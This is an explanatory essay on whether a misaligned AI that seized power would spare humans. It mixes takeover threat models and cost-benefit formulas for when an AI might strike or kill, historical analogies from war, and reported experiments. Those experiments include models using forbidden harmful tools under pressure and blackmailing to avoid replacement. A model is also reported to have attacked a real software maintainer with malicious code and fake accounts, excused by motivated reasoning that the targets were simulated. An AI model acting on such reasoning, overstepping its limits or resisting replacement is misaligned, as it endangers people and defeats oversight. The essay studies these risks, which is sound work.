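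One critic of Greenblatt's estimates thinks such a middle outcome unlikely. The critic expects people to resist desperately rather than let industry boil the oceans. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or threaten it enough that it exterminated them. Armies, hospitals, power grids and factories limit deaths while they work, but once they fail, little protects the survivors. An AI growing exponentially stronger would also pass quickly from being unable to kill half of humanity to being able to kill everyone many times over.

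The critic compares deaths from an AI takeover to deaths in airliner accidents. The great majority of accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers. By this reasoning, an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly all of them, whereas Greenblatt gives much more weight to outcomes in between.

Goldstein gives another reason why a war with AIs might become total. Human enemies often limit their wars by stopping at lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no territory, cities or civilians, so neither side would have an obvious place to stop. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers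 to limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The all-or-nothing argument is strongest for an AI that can kill people but cannot yet subdue them. A much stronger AI could defeat those who fought and leave the rest alive. It could also build shelters before its industry made the surface unlivable, which would give people less reason to fight. If it had quietly taken control of armies and factories beforehand, people might not be able to resist. The comparison with airliners is also weak because a takeover, unlike a crash, could last for months, giving either side time to change course.

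### AIs that cannot wait

An AI that could wait until it was far stronger than humanity would have less to gain by killing people. But its developer might replace it first, or another AI might overtake it.

Suppose that an AI's chance of a successful takeover would be g times as high after a year, and that it has a probability s of still being in a position to try. If it would lose nothing by failing, it does better by waiting only if:

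s × g > 1

If an AI's chance of a successful takeover doubles each year, it waits as long as it is more likely than not to last the year. If it expects its developer to replace it within months, it acts at once. The formula does not include the AI's current chance of success, so an AI with a 1% chance may be just as ready to act as one with a 50% chance.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines AIs in this position. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically, and an early one has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In the paper's fictional example, such an AI is in use in March 2028. It sabotages some safety research but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of being caught. Its developer deploys a more capable model in December 2028, which eventually leads to a takeover.

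The early AI could try to help its successor, but the two might want different things. It could also try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers had already failed to give the early AI the goals they intended. Redwood Research therefore suggests offering the early AI a deal. If it revealed its misalignment and stopped its sabotage, a donation would go to a foundation that represented its interests.

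If an AI has a 1% chance of taking everything and a 50% chance of receiving what humans offer it, the offer has to be worth more than 2% of everything. That assumes the AI values each further galaxy as much as the first. An AI that wanted only a comfortable existence for itself, or more spending on animal welfare, might accept far less. Redwood Research considers credibility the main difficulty, because an AI may doubt that humans will keep their side of the deal once they have what they need. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats would not work instead, because further penalties cannot make an AI worse off if it already expects humans to switch it off.

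Time pressure makes takeover attempts more dangerous for humans in two ways. An AI that acts early has a low p, so the same gain in security outweighs a stronger concern for humans. It also gives up the chance to build machines that would let it hold people captive instead of killing them. Redwood Research's notes mention that even unsuccessful attempts might kill many people, and that with many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths.

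An AI that still depends on human labour would destroy itself by killing everyone, however little time it had left, so time pressure alone does not give it a reason to do so. The danger is greatest if an AI is under pressure just after it becomes able to do without people.

### When guarding people becomes cheap

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano and Shulman argued that an established AI could guard humans using a negligible share of its resources. The same guards would take a much larger share of a young industry. Suppose that guarding one person takes a kilowatt, ten times the power that a human body uses. Guarding eight billion people would then take 8 × 10¹² watts, which is:

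- about 42% of the world's present energy supply;
- 0.7% of the power that industry could use at the 1% heat level;
- two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

An AI without rivals could bear even the first of these. If it set aside 42% of its starting power for guards and reinvested the rest, it would end up about 0.8 doublings behind. With yearly doubling, that is a delay of nine or ten months, which would lose it about one part in 6 billion of the reachable galaxies. But it would have only 58% as much industry as an equal rival that had no people to guard.

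The larger problem at the start is that the guards do not exist yet. An AI that has just taken power has to build them or take over existing cameras, computers and police forces. Until it has done so, people can still organise against it, and it cannot remove that risk immediately, however patient it is or however many resources it can spare.

Later, an AI that cared very little about humans would spare them only if the risk they posed was extremely low. If v is one billionth, and people could threaten the AI for 30 years, the risk to its hold on power would have to be below about three in 100 billion a year. Christiano's guess about a moderately advanced civilisation would meet that standard. The threat would probably not last for ever, because once the AI's probes had left for other galaxies at close to their top speed, people on Earth could not catch them, and most of what the AI owned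 would be out of human reach.

Killing people would also become easier as the AI grew stronger. Goldstein compares the extreme case to humans stepping on anthills, because conflict would harm the AI less as the gap in power widened. A very strong AI would gain and risk almost nothing by killing humans. An AI with no preference either way would kill them if that took less effort than guarding them.

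### How the cost changes over time

Putting these effects together gives a curve that starts below zero, rises to a peak and then falls almost to nothing. The figures in this table are invented to show its shape:

| Stage | Chance of keeping power if the AI spares humans | Chance if it kills them | Smallest v that saves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on human labour | 20% | 1% | None needed |
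| It can run its industry alone but cannot guard everyone | 80% | 90% | 12.5% |
| It has guards almost everywhere | 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| It has spread beyond Earth | Almost 100% | Higher by one part in a trillion | One part in a trillion |

In the last stage, most of what the AI gives up by sparing humans comes from delay and, if it has rivals, from losses to them. In earlier stages, most of it is security.

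The height and length of the peak depend on the time between the AI becoming able to do without people and becoming able to guard them. It could probably keep a small industry going with far fewer robots than it would need to control eight billion people, though it might gain both abilities at about the same time, since replacing human workers would also take a great many robots. If it needed 10 million robots to run the industry and a billion to control people, it would have to double its stock between six and seven times to get from one to the other. This would take nearly seven years if the stock doubled yearly, and nearly seven weeks if it doubled weekly. Faster growth makes a pause more damaging to an AI with rivals, but it would also shorten this dangerous period.

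A patient AI might avoid the peak entirely by working for humans until it could both replace and guard them, and only then taking power. A year's delay would lose it so few galaxies that waiting would be worthwhile if it improved the AI's chances by even a millionth. Greenblatt's point about building up power quietly is a reason to think a capable AI would prefer this course. It would have to attempt a riskier takeover if it expected humans to replace it or discover its aims, or if a rival was about to move first.

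Whether humans are in the most danger when the AI has the most to lose by sparing them depends on how much it cares about them. A wholly indifferent AI might keep people alive while it needs them and kill them at any time afterwards, including at the end, when it would lose almost nothing by sparing them. The AIs in *AI 2027* kill people when they have almost nothing to gain by it. Greenblatt, who allows for indifferent AIs and for races between AIs, guesses in Redwood Research's notes that industrial expansion is about three times as likely as the takeover itself to cause extinction.

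An AI that valued human survival at half the prize would spare people at every stage in the table, although it might still kill some in the fighting. The peak matters most for AIs between these extremes. An AI with a v of one thousandth would willingly guard people in the third stage and have no reason to harm them in the fourth, but it would kill them if it had to secure its power in the second.

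## Historical cases: what happened to those who had been spared when war or scarcity came

No AI has yet held power over humanity, but people have often held power over prisoners, foreign civilians or animals and spared them when it took little sacrifice. What they did when war or scarcity came is some evidence of whether such restraint fails under pressure. Famous examples are a biased sample, though, because chroniclers write about massacres but rarely about ordinary days when guards fed their prisoners. Studies that cover every war of a certain kind are less biased because they include the wars in which restraint held.

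### Civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes asked why governments attack civilians despite laws against it and doubts about whether it works. He analysed interstate wars between 1816 and 2003, estimating the effect of each possible cause while holding the others constant. The two main causes were desperation to win and to save their own soldiers' lives in a long war of attrition, and a desire to annex the land where the civilians lived. According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), the data cover 100 wars, and attacks on civilians include indiscriminate bombing of cities, starvation blockades, massacres and forced relocation.

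An AI could face both pressures. A government in a war of attrition fears losing to a rival, as an AI in a race would. A government that annexes territory expects its new subjects to rebel, and an AI that had just taken power might expect the same of humans.

Both causes also predict how badly states treat captured soldiers. In the interstate wars from 1898 to 2003, a captor with average characteristics had a 31% chance of abusing its prisoners widely and systematically. That chance was about twice as high in wars of attrition as in other wars, and about three times as high when the captor wanted to annex territory. These figures use Downes's classification of the wars, so they extend his result to prisoners but don't test whether he identified the wars of attrition correctly.

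Governments that attacked civilians usually hoped for a large gain, such as an earlier surrender. The statistics therefore show that pressure changes behaviour, but they don't show that people abandon restraint for a small gain.

The British camps of the Boer War come closer to testing that. The army burned farms to deprive Boer fighters of supplies and put their families in camps, where about 28,000 people died, most of them children. Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War*, says the army did not intend these deaths, and quotes the historian Thomas Pakenham's verdict that Lord Kitchener, the British commander, did not desire them but "was simply not interested". After an outcry in Britain, civilian officials took over the camps and improved the food and sanitation. The annual death rate among the Boers fell from about 34% in October 1901 to about 7% in February 1902, although the war went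 on until May. Britain had the means to save most of those who died, even in wartime, but did not use them until someone with authority cared enough to do so.

Restraint is easier for a side that is winning comfortably. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a Baghdad bunker that planners had mistaken for a command centre, killing 200 to 300 civilians sheltering there. US officials then banned further air strikes on the city, and American aircraft hit few targets there for the rest of the war. Downes attributes such restraint to the speed of the victory, which let the United States win without giving up its norms. He doubts this restraint would survive a war against a stronger enemy.

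Norms against deliberate killing also do little to prevent unintended deaths. Duck of Minerva calculated from Downes's data that such deaths made up 17% of civilian deaths in interstate wars between 1823 and 1900, and 59% since 1990. The calculation is rough, because it treats every civilian death in a war as unintended if the government responsible had no policy of attacking civilians. An AI might similarly refuse to attack people but still let its industry make the planet too hot for them.

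The historian Hew Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, thinks Downes looks for too simple an explanation. He argues that Germany partly caused its own hunger during the First World War by taking workers off farms and distributing food badly, and that many effects of the British blockade were indirect and unforeseen. He also thinks democracies attacked civilians partly because they believed suffering people would overthrow their rulers. If so, their choice depended on a theory of how to win as well as on desperation, and the theory was sometimes wrong, as when Allied bombing did not turn the Germans against Hitler.

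Newer data on armed groups give Downes's account of desperation only limited support. *Global Comparison of Warring Groups in 2002–2007* (Hicks, Lee et al., 2011) examined all 226 governments, rebel groups and other organised forces that fought in those years. It found that 61% did not deliberately kill any civilians. The odds that a group had deliberately killed civilians were about three times as high for groups that fought for three years as for those that fought for one, and about eight times as high for groups that fought for four.

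Longer wars give groups more time to start killing civilians, which could account for most of this pattern even though it looks like restraint wearing out. About 21% of the groups that fought for one year killed civilians. If every group had that same chance of starting each year, the odds that a group had killed civilians would be nearly four times as high after three years as after one, slightly more than Hicks and colleagues found. After six years they would be about 12 times as high, but the actual figure was under six. Among the groups that targeted civilians, those in longer wars also did so in a smaller share of their killings.

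The number of rivals and how they fight one another may matter more than how long they fight. Dorff, Gallop and Minhas, in *Network Competition and Civilian Targeting During Civil Conflict*, measured competition in a civil war as:

1 − Σsᵢ²

sᵢ is the share of the fighting that involves group i. If three rebel groups fight only the government, the government's share is a half, each rebel group's is a sixth, and the measure is 0.67. If four groups all fight one another equally, it is 0.75. In computer simulations and in data from civil wars, armed groups killed more civilians when competition was higher, after allowing for the number of groups and the number of battles. Several moderately violent rivals were more dangerous to civilians than one extremely violent group.

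This supports the view that humans would be in more danger from many AIs fighting one another than from one AI that dominated the rest. However, the armed groups in the simulations hurt civilians to win their support or to stop them from helping a rival. An AI would have this motive only while human help still mattered, so the finding applies best to the early part of a takeover.

### Animals

People protect wild animals mostly out of concern, since the animals cannot retaliate or bargain. In *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018), the ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle measured how well that protection survives war. Their study covered 253 populations of large plant-eaters, such as elephants and hippos, between 1946 and 2010, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

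The frequency of armed conflict predicted the animals' decline better than any other factor tested. Populations held steady in peacetime but began to shrink with as little as one year of conflict every two to five decades, and they almost always shrank where wars were frequent. The number of people killed in the fighting, droughts, the size of the reserve and the quality of government made no significant difference.

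A small war did about as much harm as a large one, which suggests that most of the damage came from the collapse of protection. During a war, rangers leave, money for the parks stops, and soldiers and hungry families hunt. Scientific American's *Protected Wildlife Is a Major Casualty In War-Torn Areas of Africa* adds that more poachers kill elephants for ivory. Protecting the animals had not been expensive, but it took daily work that even a minor war could interrupt.

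Few populations disappeared completely. *The ecological costs of war* (2018) reports that the large animals in Mozambique's Gorongosa National Park have recovered after a civil war that nearly wiped them out. A species may therefore survive a brief failure of protection, although most of the individuals alive at the time die.

The mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes did much better. Their forest lies where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and from 1990 the region went through the Rwandan civil war, the aftermath of the 1994 genocide and two wars in Congo. Hundreds of thousands of refugees camped nearby and cut trees for firewood. Soldiers and poachers killed at least a dozen gorillas in the 1990s, a serious loss for such a small population. Yet surveyors counted about 320 gorillas in 1989, 380 in 2003, 480 in 2010 and just over 600 in 2016.

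This restraint deprived local people of farmland and fuel, and well over a hundred rangers have died protecting Congo's side of the forest and the park around it. The gorillas survived partly because the rangers kept patrolling, with money from foreign charities, and partly because every side hoped to earn money from tourists. Rebels who held the gorillas' part of the park in 2012 ran their own gorilla tours.

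The same park had nearly 30,000 hippos in the 1970s and fewer than 1,000 by 2005, because soldiers and militias killed them for meat and ivory. They gained more from killing a hippo than from sparing it, and nobody guarded the hippos as closely.

The gorillas' value also made them targets. In 2007 gunmen shot several of them without taking the meat or the infants, which poachers usually want. Investigators suspected people in the illegal charcoal trade, which the gorillas hindered by giving officials a reason to protect the trees. Similarly, if one AI valued humans, a rival could harm them to make it back down.

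In Britain, many people had animals they loved put down before any real shortage began. Owners had an estimated 750,000 cats and dogs killed in 1939, or about a quarter of the country's pets. Most of these deaths came around the outbreak of war in September. The historian Hilda Kean puts the number in London at about 400,000.

Keeping a cat or a dog had taken some scraps and a little money. The main change in September 1939 was in what owners expected. They feared air raids and food shortages, and remembered the strays that people had abandoned in the First World War. In a pamphlet, the government advised them to send their animals to the countryside and described putting them down as the kindest choice if they could not. Food rationing did not begin until January 1940, and the sustained bombing of London not until that September. People recognised almost at once that the killing had been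 unnecessary.

Owners had alternatives. The Duchess of Hamilton appealed on the BBC for country homes for the animals and took some in on her own estate. Owners spared about three-quarters of the pets, and many who had their pets killed believed they were saving them from a worse death. The episode is good evidence that a frightening forecast can lead people to kill animals they had been keeping, but weaker evidence that people will kill to save a small expense.

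In August 1943, Tokyo's new governor, Shigeo Odachi, ordered the Ueno Zoo to kill its dangerous animals, which it had fed and guarded through years of war. The stated reason was that bombs might break open the cages. Keepers poisoned most of the big cats and bears. They starved the three elephants, the last of which died on 23 September.

The danger was real but not immediate, since American bombers did not start regular raids on Tokyo until November 1944. The zoo had also tried to send animals to the northern city of Sendai, but the governor did not allow it. The historian Frederick Litten concluded that the governor mainly wanted to shock the public into taking the war seriously. The city held a memorial service for the animals in early September, while two of the elephants were still starving out of sight. In Nagoya, the zoo's director argued for sparing his elephants, and two survived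 the war even though bombers devastated the city.

Killing the elephants saved the governor hardly any food or labour. He had them killed because people were fond of them, so their deaths would send a message. An AI might likewise kill humans to influence its rivals or the survivors, even if it would lose little by sparing them.

### Prisoners

At Agincourt in northern France, on 25 October 1415, an English army of 6,000 to 8,000 men under Henry V beat a French army about twice as large or larger and took many prisoners. A captured nobleman could bring his captor a large ransom, so the English had a strong reason to keep him alive until doing so suddenly became dangerous.

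Then a French force attacked the English baggage, and the remaining French cavalry seemed about to charge. Few men were free to guard the prisoners, who could have picked up weapons from the field and attacked from behind. The prisoners could promise to stay out of the fight, but Henry could not enforce the promise. The same commitment problem could wreck a bargain between AIs. Henry ordered his men to kill the prisoners. Some refused, probably because they did not want to lose the ransoms, so he gave the job to about 200 archers.

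The charge never came, and Henry stopped the killing. Between 700 and 2,200 prisoners survived, but nobody knows how many died. The military historian John Keegan thought that Henry wanted above all to terrify the prisoners into keeping still. The killing was unnecessary in hindsight, but it is harder to judge by what Henry knew at the time, because he stood to lose far more in a defeat than the ransoms were worth. Under the security rule for an AI taking power, even a modest increase in the risk of defeat would have outweighed the ransoms.

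Less than five weeks earlier, Henry had besieged the French town of Harfleur, accepted its surrender on terms, and treated its defenders as prisoners of war. His attitude to the French had presumably not changed by Agincourt, but there he had only minutes to decide and too few guards. An AI that had taken power without enough machines to watch everyone might be in the same position.

Modern states have spared prisoners for years at considerable expense. For part of the First World War, Austria-Hungary spent more on looking after its 1.8 million prisoners than on explosives. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides treated their captives fairly well, although both were autocracies with large racial and cultural differences between them.

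Captors often refrain from abusing prisoners because the enemy has prisoners too. In 1942 Britain and Germany began shackling their prisoners of war, but neither went on to anything worse, and they eventually settled the dispute. Winston Churchill wanted Britain to treat its prisoners properly partly because he feared abuses would set off massacres on both sides.

The wars from 1898 to 2003 fit this explanation, though not conclusively. States whose own soldiers suffered severe abuse were more than twice as likely to inflict it on others. Severe abuse was about half as likely when both sides held prisoners, but this difference could be due to chance. Law made a difference mainly when both sides had ratified the same treaty, and even then the evidence is weak. Captors were more likely to abuse prisoners severely in wars that began after the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

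Democracies, too, treat people better when their side can retaliate. They were less than half as likely as other states to abuse prisoners severely. Yet Downes found in *Restraint or Propellant* that democracies were more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians in a war. One possible reason is that democracies mostly fight abroad, where the enemy can capture their soldiers but can't easily reach their civilians. If democratic values alone explained the restraint toward prisoners, they should have protected foreign civilians as well.

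Reciprocity fails when one side can no longer retaliate. Germany treated Polish prisoners brutally in 1939, when it was winning easily and had little reason to fear reprisals. The Allies took worse care of German prisoners at the end of the Second World War, once Germany held no Allied soldiers, though food and transport were also short.

Holding each other's prisoners may not protect them if a captor wants the enemy's land or despises its people. About 60% of the Soviet soldiers captured by Germany died, compared with fewer than one in twenty of its British and American prisoners. The Soviet Union also held German prisoners, but this did not protect its own men. Germany intended to settle Soviet territory, regarded the people there as inferior and planned to feed its army with their food.

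Humans could not count on reciprocity after a takeover, because they would have no way to retaliate. They might still benefit from it indirectly if several AIs had similar power and one of them cared about people, since that AI could threaten to punish any rival that harmed them. This protection would last only as long as the AI could carry out its threats.

### How well human behaviour predicts an AI's

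Several of these killings depended on emotions and mistakes that an AI might not share. An AI with good forecasts would have known in September 1939 that London's pets were in no immediate danger. It would also not need the hatred that many German soldiers felt for their enemy on the eastern front, and it might guard prisoners without tiring or panicking.

But an AI might also lack the strong feelings that made people hold back. British voters were horrified by the Boer camps, and most pet owners could not bear to kill their animals. An AI that only slightly preferred humans to survive would have much less reluctance to overcome. Better information would not protect people either if it correctly showed that killing them would make the AI safer.

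The cases also differ in how many decisions had to go well. Each pet depended on its own owner, so one owner's panic did not endanger other people's pets, and most animals survived. Everyone on Earth depends on the same atmosphere, which a single AI could ruin. In 2002–2007, 61% of armed groups held back, but it would not be enough for the same share of AIs to do so.

Selection bias affects even the statistical studies, which start from wars and so leave out crises in which neither side fought. The three mass killings described here are well known because they seemed shocking or senseless, and nobody has counted the commanders who faced a similar scare and spared their prisoners. But some of the worst failures of restraint may also be missing, because a people whose conquerors killed everyone would have left no one to describe it.

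Sparing others would have taken more than a billionth of what any of these people owned. Even if feeding a cat took only a thousandth of a household's income, that share is a million times larger. The decisions of owners who gave up their pets are therefore weak evidence of what an AI with no rivals would do. They are more relevant to an AI in a race, which could lose a percent or more of the total by pausing for a month. When sparing others meant losing roughly that much, people sometimes accepted the loss and sometimes chose to kill.

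## Experiments on whether AI models drop protections under pressure

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, which nobody can do with the commanders and pet owners of the past. Today's models are far too weak to take over the world, and the gains in these tests are only simulated. Still, if a model respects a protection only until doing so requires a large sacrifice, a stronger AI built in a similar way might do the same with protections for humans.

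The tests use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In most tests, the model acts as an agent, which means it can use software tools and take many steps on its own.

### Whether pressure makes models do more harm

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 12 models a task and two simulated tools that could supposedly complete it. One tool was safe, and the other would do serious damage, for example by breaking into a protected computer system. The instructions described the damage and forbade the model to use the harmful tool. The safe tool always returned an error that the model could not fix, so a model that obeyed the rule failed its task.

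A model that kept resisting received up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last. In some runs, the messages warned of a deadline, lost revenue, failing computers or the model's own replacement. In others, they offered it more influence or told it that people were checking less and less of its work. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that could copy themselves.

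Before any pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of tasks on average. By the end of the messages, they had used it in 46.9%. This looks like strong evidence that pressure erodes restraint, but the second figure counts every task in which a model used the tool at any point in up to 13 rounds, while the first covers a single round. Longer tests give a model more chances to misbehave, just as longer wars give armed groups more time to start killing civilians. The last column of this table shows how often each model would have used the tool if it had faced the same independent chance in all 13 rounds as in the first:

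| Model | Before any pressure | By the end of the messages | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | Over 99% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash misbehaved more often than repetition could explain. But the calculation overstates how much repetition can explain, because a model that has refused once in a given situation will probably refuse again. There are also signs that the messages themselves had an effect. For some models, over 90% of the misuse came immediately after a pressure message, and many models mentioned the pressure when they justified what they did. Pressure therefore probably makes some models more harmful, but the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% overstates the effect. Sending 12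 neutral reminders to other copies of the models would show how large the effect is.

The models also differed greatly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equally restrained at first, but by the end one had used the harmful tool over six times as often as the other. General ability hardly predicted which models would resist the pressure.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested a harsher kind of pressure in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), parts of which are reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Models acted as AI agents inside companies and met obstacles to their goals, including plans to replace them, which can give an AI a reason to act early. Models from every major developer tested showed some willingness to do harm, such as blackmail, spying for a competitor or, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to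 someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. A model that declined to blackmail anyone had to accept what was about to happen to it, so the experiment gives little idea of what models would do if restraint required only a small sacrifice.

### Competition during training

Competition can also change a model before it faces any choice, if developers train it on whatever beats its rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and a simulated audience of 20 people picked the one it preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Before and after training, another AI model checked messages on new subjects for false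 claims and other harmful content.

Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second version of the training, the share containing false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and Qwen won 57.5% of its contests against its untrained self. Llama also won more contests on the same task, but the share of its posts containing false information fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

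The increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches is harder to explain by competition. With the simpler training, misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, yet the trained model won barely more than half of its contests. Training on any set of its own pitches might have had this effect, whether or not an audience had picked them. Training a third copy on randomly chosen pitches would test this.

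The experiment is a small example of the selection Hanson described among colonists, in which the winners' habits spread even though nobody decides to give up restraint. It only weakly supports the idea that selection would erode an AI's concern for humans, because most messages stayed truthful and El and Zou did not measure how many contests a strictly honest model would have lost.

### What models do when restraint costs them nothing

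The optimists' argument is about an AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing people. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came close to testing that case with a survival game played by four copies of the same model. Each copy uses one unit of power per turn and tries to last 13 turns. It can draw on a shared battery, receive power from another copy, or take ten units at a time from a grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The instructions forbid using the grid and describe doing so as a major ethical violation that directly harms humans.

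Mohammadi and Yavari ran the game with 11 models and three levels of resources. At the two higher levels, every copy starts with enough power to survive, so none needs to draw on the grid. At the lowest level, all four copies can still survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery.

Some models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever harmed people, however scarce power was. Others did so often, even when power was plentiful. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, which had at most 52 turns per game between them, took power from the grid an average of 19.7 times per game when resources were most plentiful and 31.3 times when power was scarce. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on 47% of its turns when resources were most plentiful and 69% when power was scarce. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

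These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Qwen and Gemini used the grid even when it didn't help them survive, as Yudkowsky would expect of an AI that did not care about people. They also used it more when they needed the power, which fits the objection from timing. But the models may have treated the exercise as a game in which more power is always better, and humans appeared only in one sentence of the instructions.

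A follow-up test is more revealing. Mohammadi and Yavari took two of the worst offenders, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added directions about guilt and moral satisfaction to their instructions:

| Model and resources | Average uses of the grid per game |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful power, original instructions | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful power, moral directions added | 1.8 |
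| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce power, original instructions | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce power, moral directions added | 20.8 |

The directions prevented about nine-tenths of the harm when power was plentiful and restraint had no downside, but only a third when power was scarce. An AI with a slight concern for humans might behave like this, sparing them except in a crisis. However, the results varied widely from game to game, and the other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the pattern less clearly. With the same directions, it used the grid 2.7 times per game when power was plentiful and 8.5 times when it was scarce, both far below its original rates.

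The game also shows that how much an AI loses by showing restraint can depend on what others do. In games that Mohammadi and Yavari examined closely, the copies emptied the shared battery within two turns. They almost never gave one another power. Among the models that left the grid alone, only about half of the copies survived, although all could have survived by sharing the battery equally. Like AIs that cannot reach an agreement, they lost far more by showing restraint than they would have if they had cooperated.

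PropensityBench offers a little more evidence about low stakes. At the mildest level, its messages mention a deadline over six months away or a revenue loss of 1% to 5%. At the harshest, the deadline is under an hour away and the company is close to bankruptcy. When models used the harmful tool, they did so on average after only two or three of the 12 messages, so many used it while the threatened loss was still small. But refusing always meant failing the task. No model could choose a safe tool that worked slightly less well, a choice much closer to the one the optimists have in mind.

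### Telling a model that its victim is real

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and some of its usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the limits of the test and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

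In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

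Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 carried out the attack because it was mistaken about who was real. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. They replayed the attack with a simulated internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 statements into this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the attack.

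With about four of the statements in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16, it still kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in three of 25. The direct prohibition therefore greatly reduced the attacks, which the information that a real person would suffer had not done. Even three attacks are worrying, although the prohibition was in a summary of the model's earlier work, and a company would normally put it in the model's instructions.

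Other models showed a similar gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would do real harm. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly showed it. In PropensityBench, too, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, but many then used it. Asking an AI whether it cares about people is therefore a poor way to measure how much it would give up for them.

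Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for the conclusion that let it finish its task. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often replied that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. They concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", though they could not examine its training to find the cause.

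This weakness matters for the rule that an AI spares humans if it values their survival more than what it must give up to spare them. The rule assumes that the AI judges correctly what its actions will do to people. If sparing people meant giving up something it wanted, an AI might convince itself that its industry would not kill anyone, or that the people in its way were not real. It could then fail to spare them even though it cared about human survival as much as before.

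Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 new simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and each of the other four in 1% or less. When they held back, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but it might have if that had been easier.

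Even a low rate in such a test would be too high if a single AI could make Earth unlivable. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in 300 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Whether models know they are being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, so test results can be wrong in either direction. If it believes the whole environment is fake, it may attack people it would have spared in reality. If it guesses that researchers are checking its morals, it may behave better than it otherwise would.

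Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both suspicions in the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. This reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% with each of the other models. Astra's 32% attack rate might therefore be higher than it would be in reality, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise in any case.

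Mythos 5 suspected a test of its morals in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models suspected one much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had better values or were better at noticing the test, so the newest models' low attack rates are weak evidence of restraint.

This problem applies less to the July incident, because the internet and the people targeted were real. Models also sometimes suspect a simulation when there is none. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such suspicions in 0.76% of its internal use of AI. So a model's claim that nothing around it is real is not a good reason to dismiss what it does next.

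Some experiments reveal their purpose in the instructions. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) studies models whose survival is under threat, and its prompt begins by announcing a "scenario simulation". The model must choose between obeying laws and ethics and preserving itself, then give one answer for its users to see and another as its secret inner thoughts. A model may treat this as a request for a story about a scheming machine. Its answer would then show how it predicts such a machine would act, but reveal little about how the model itself would act.

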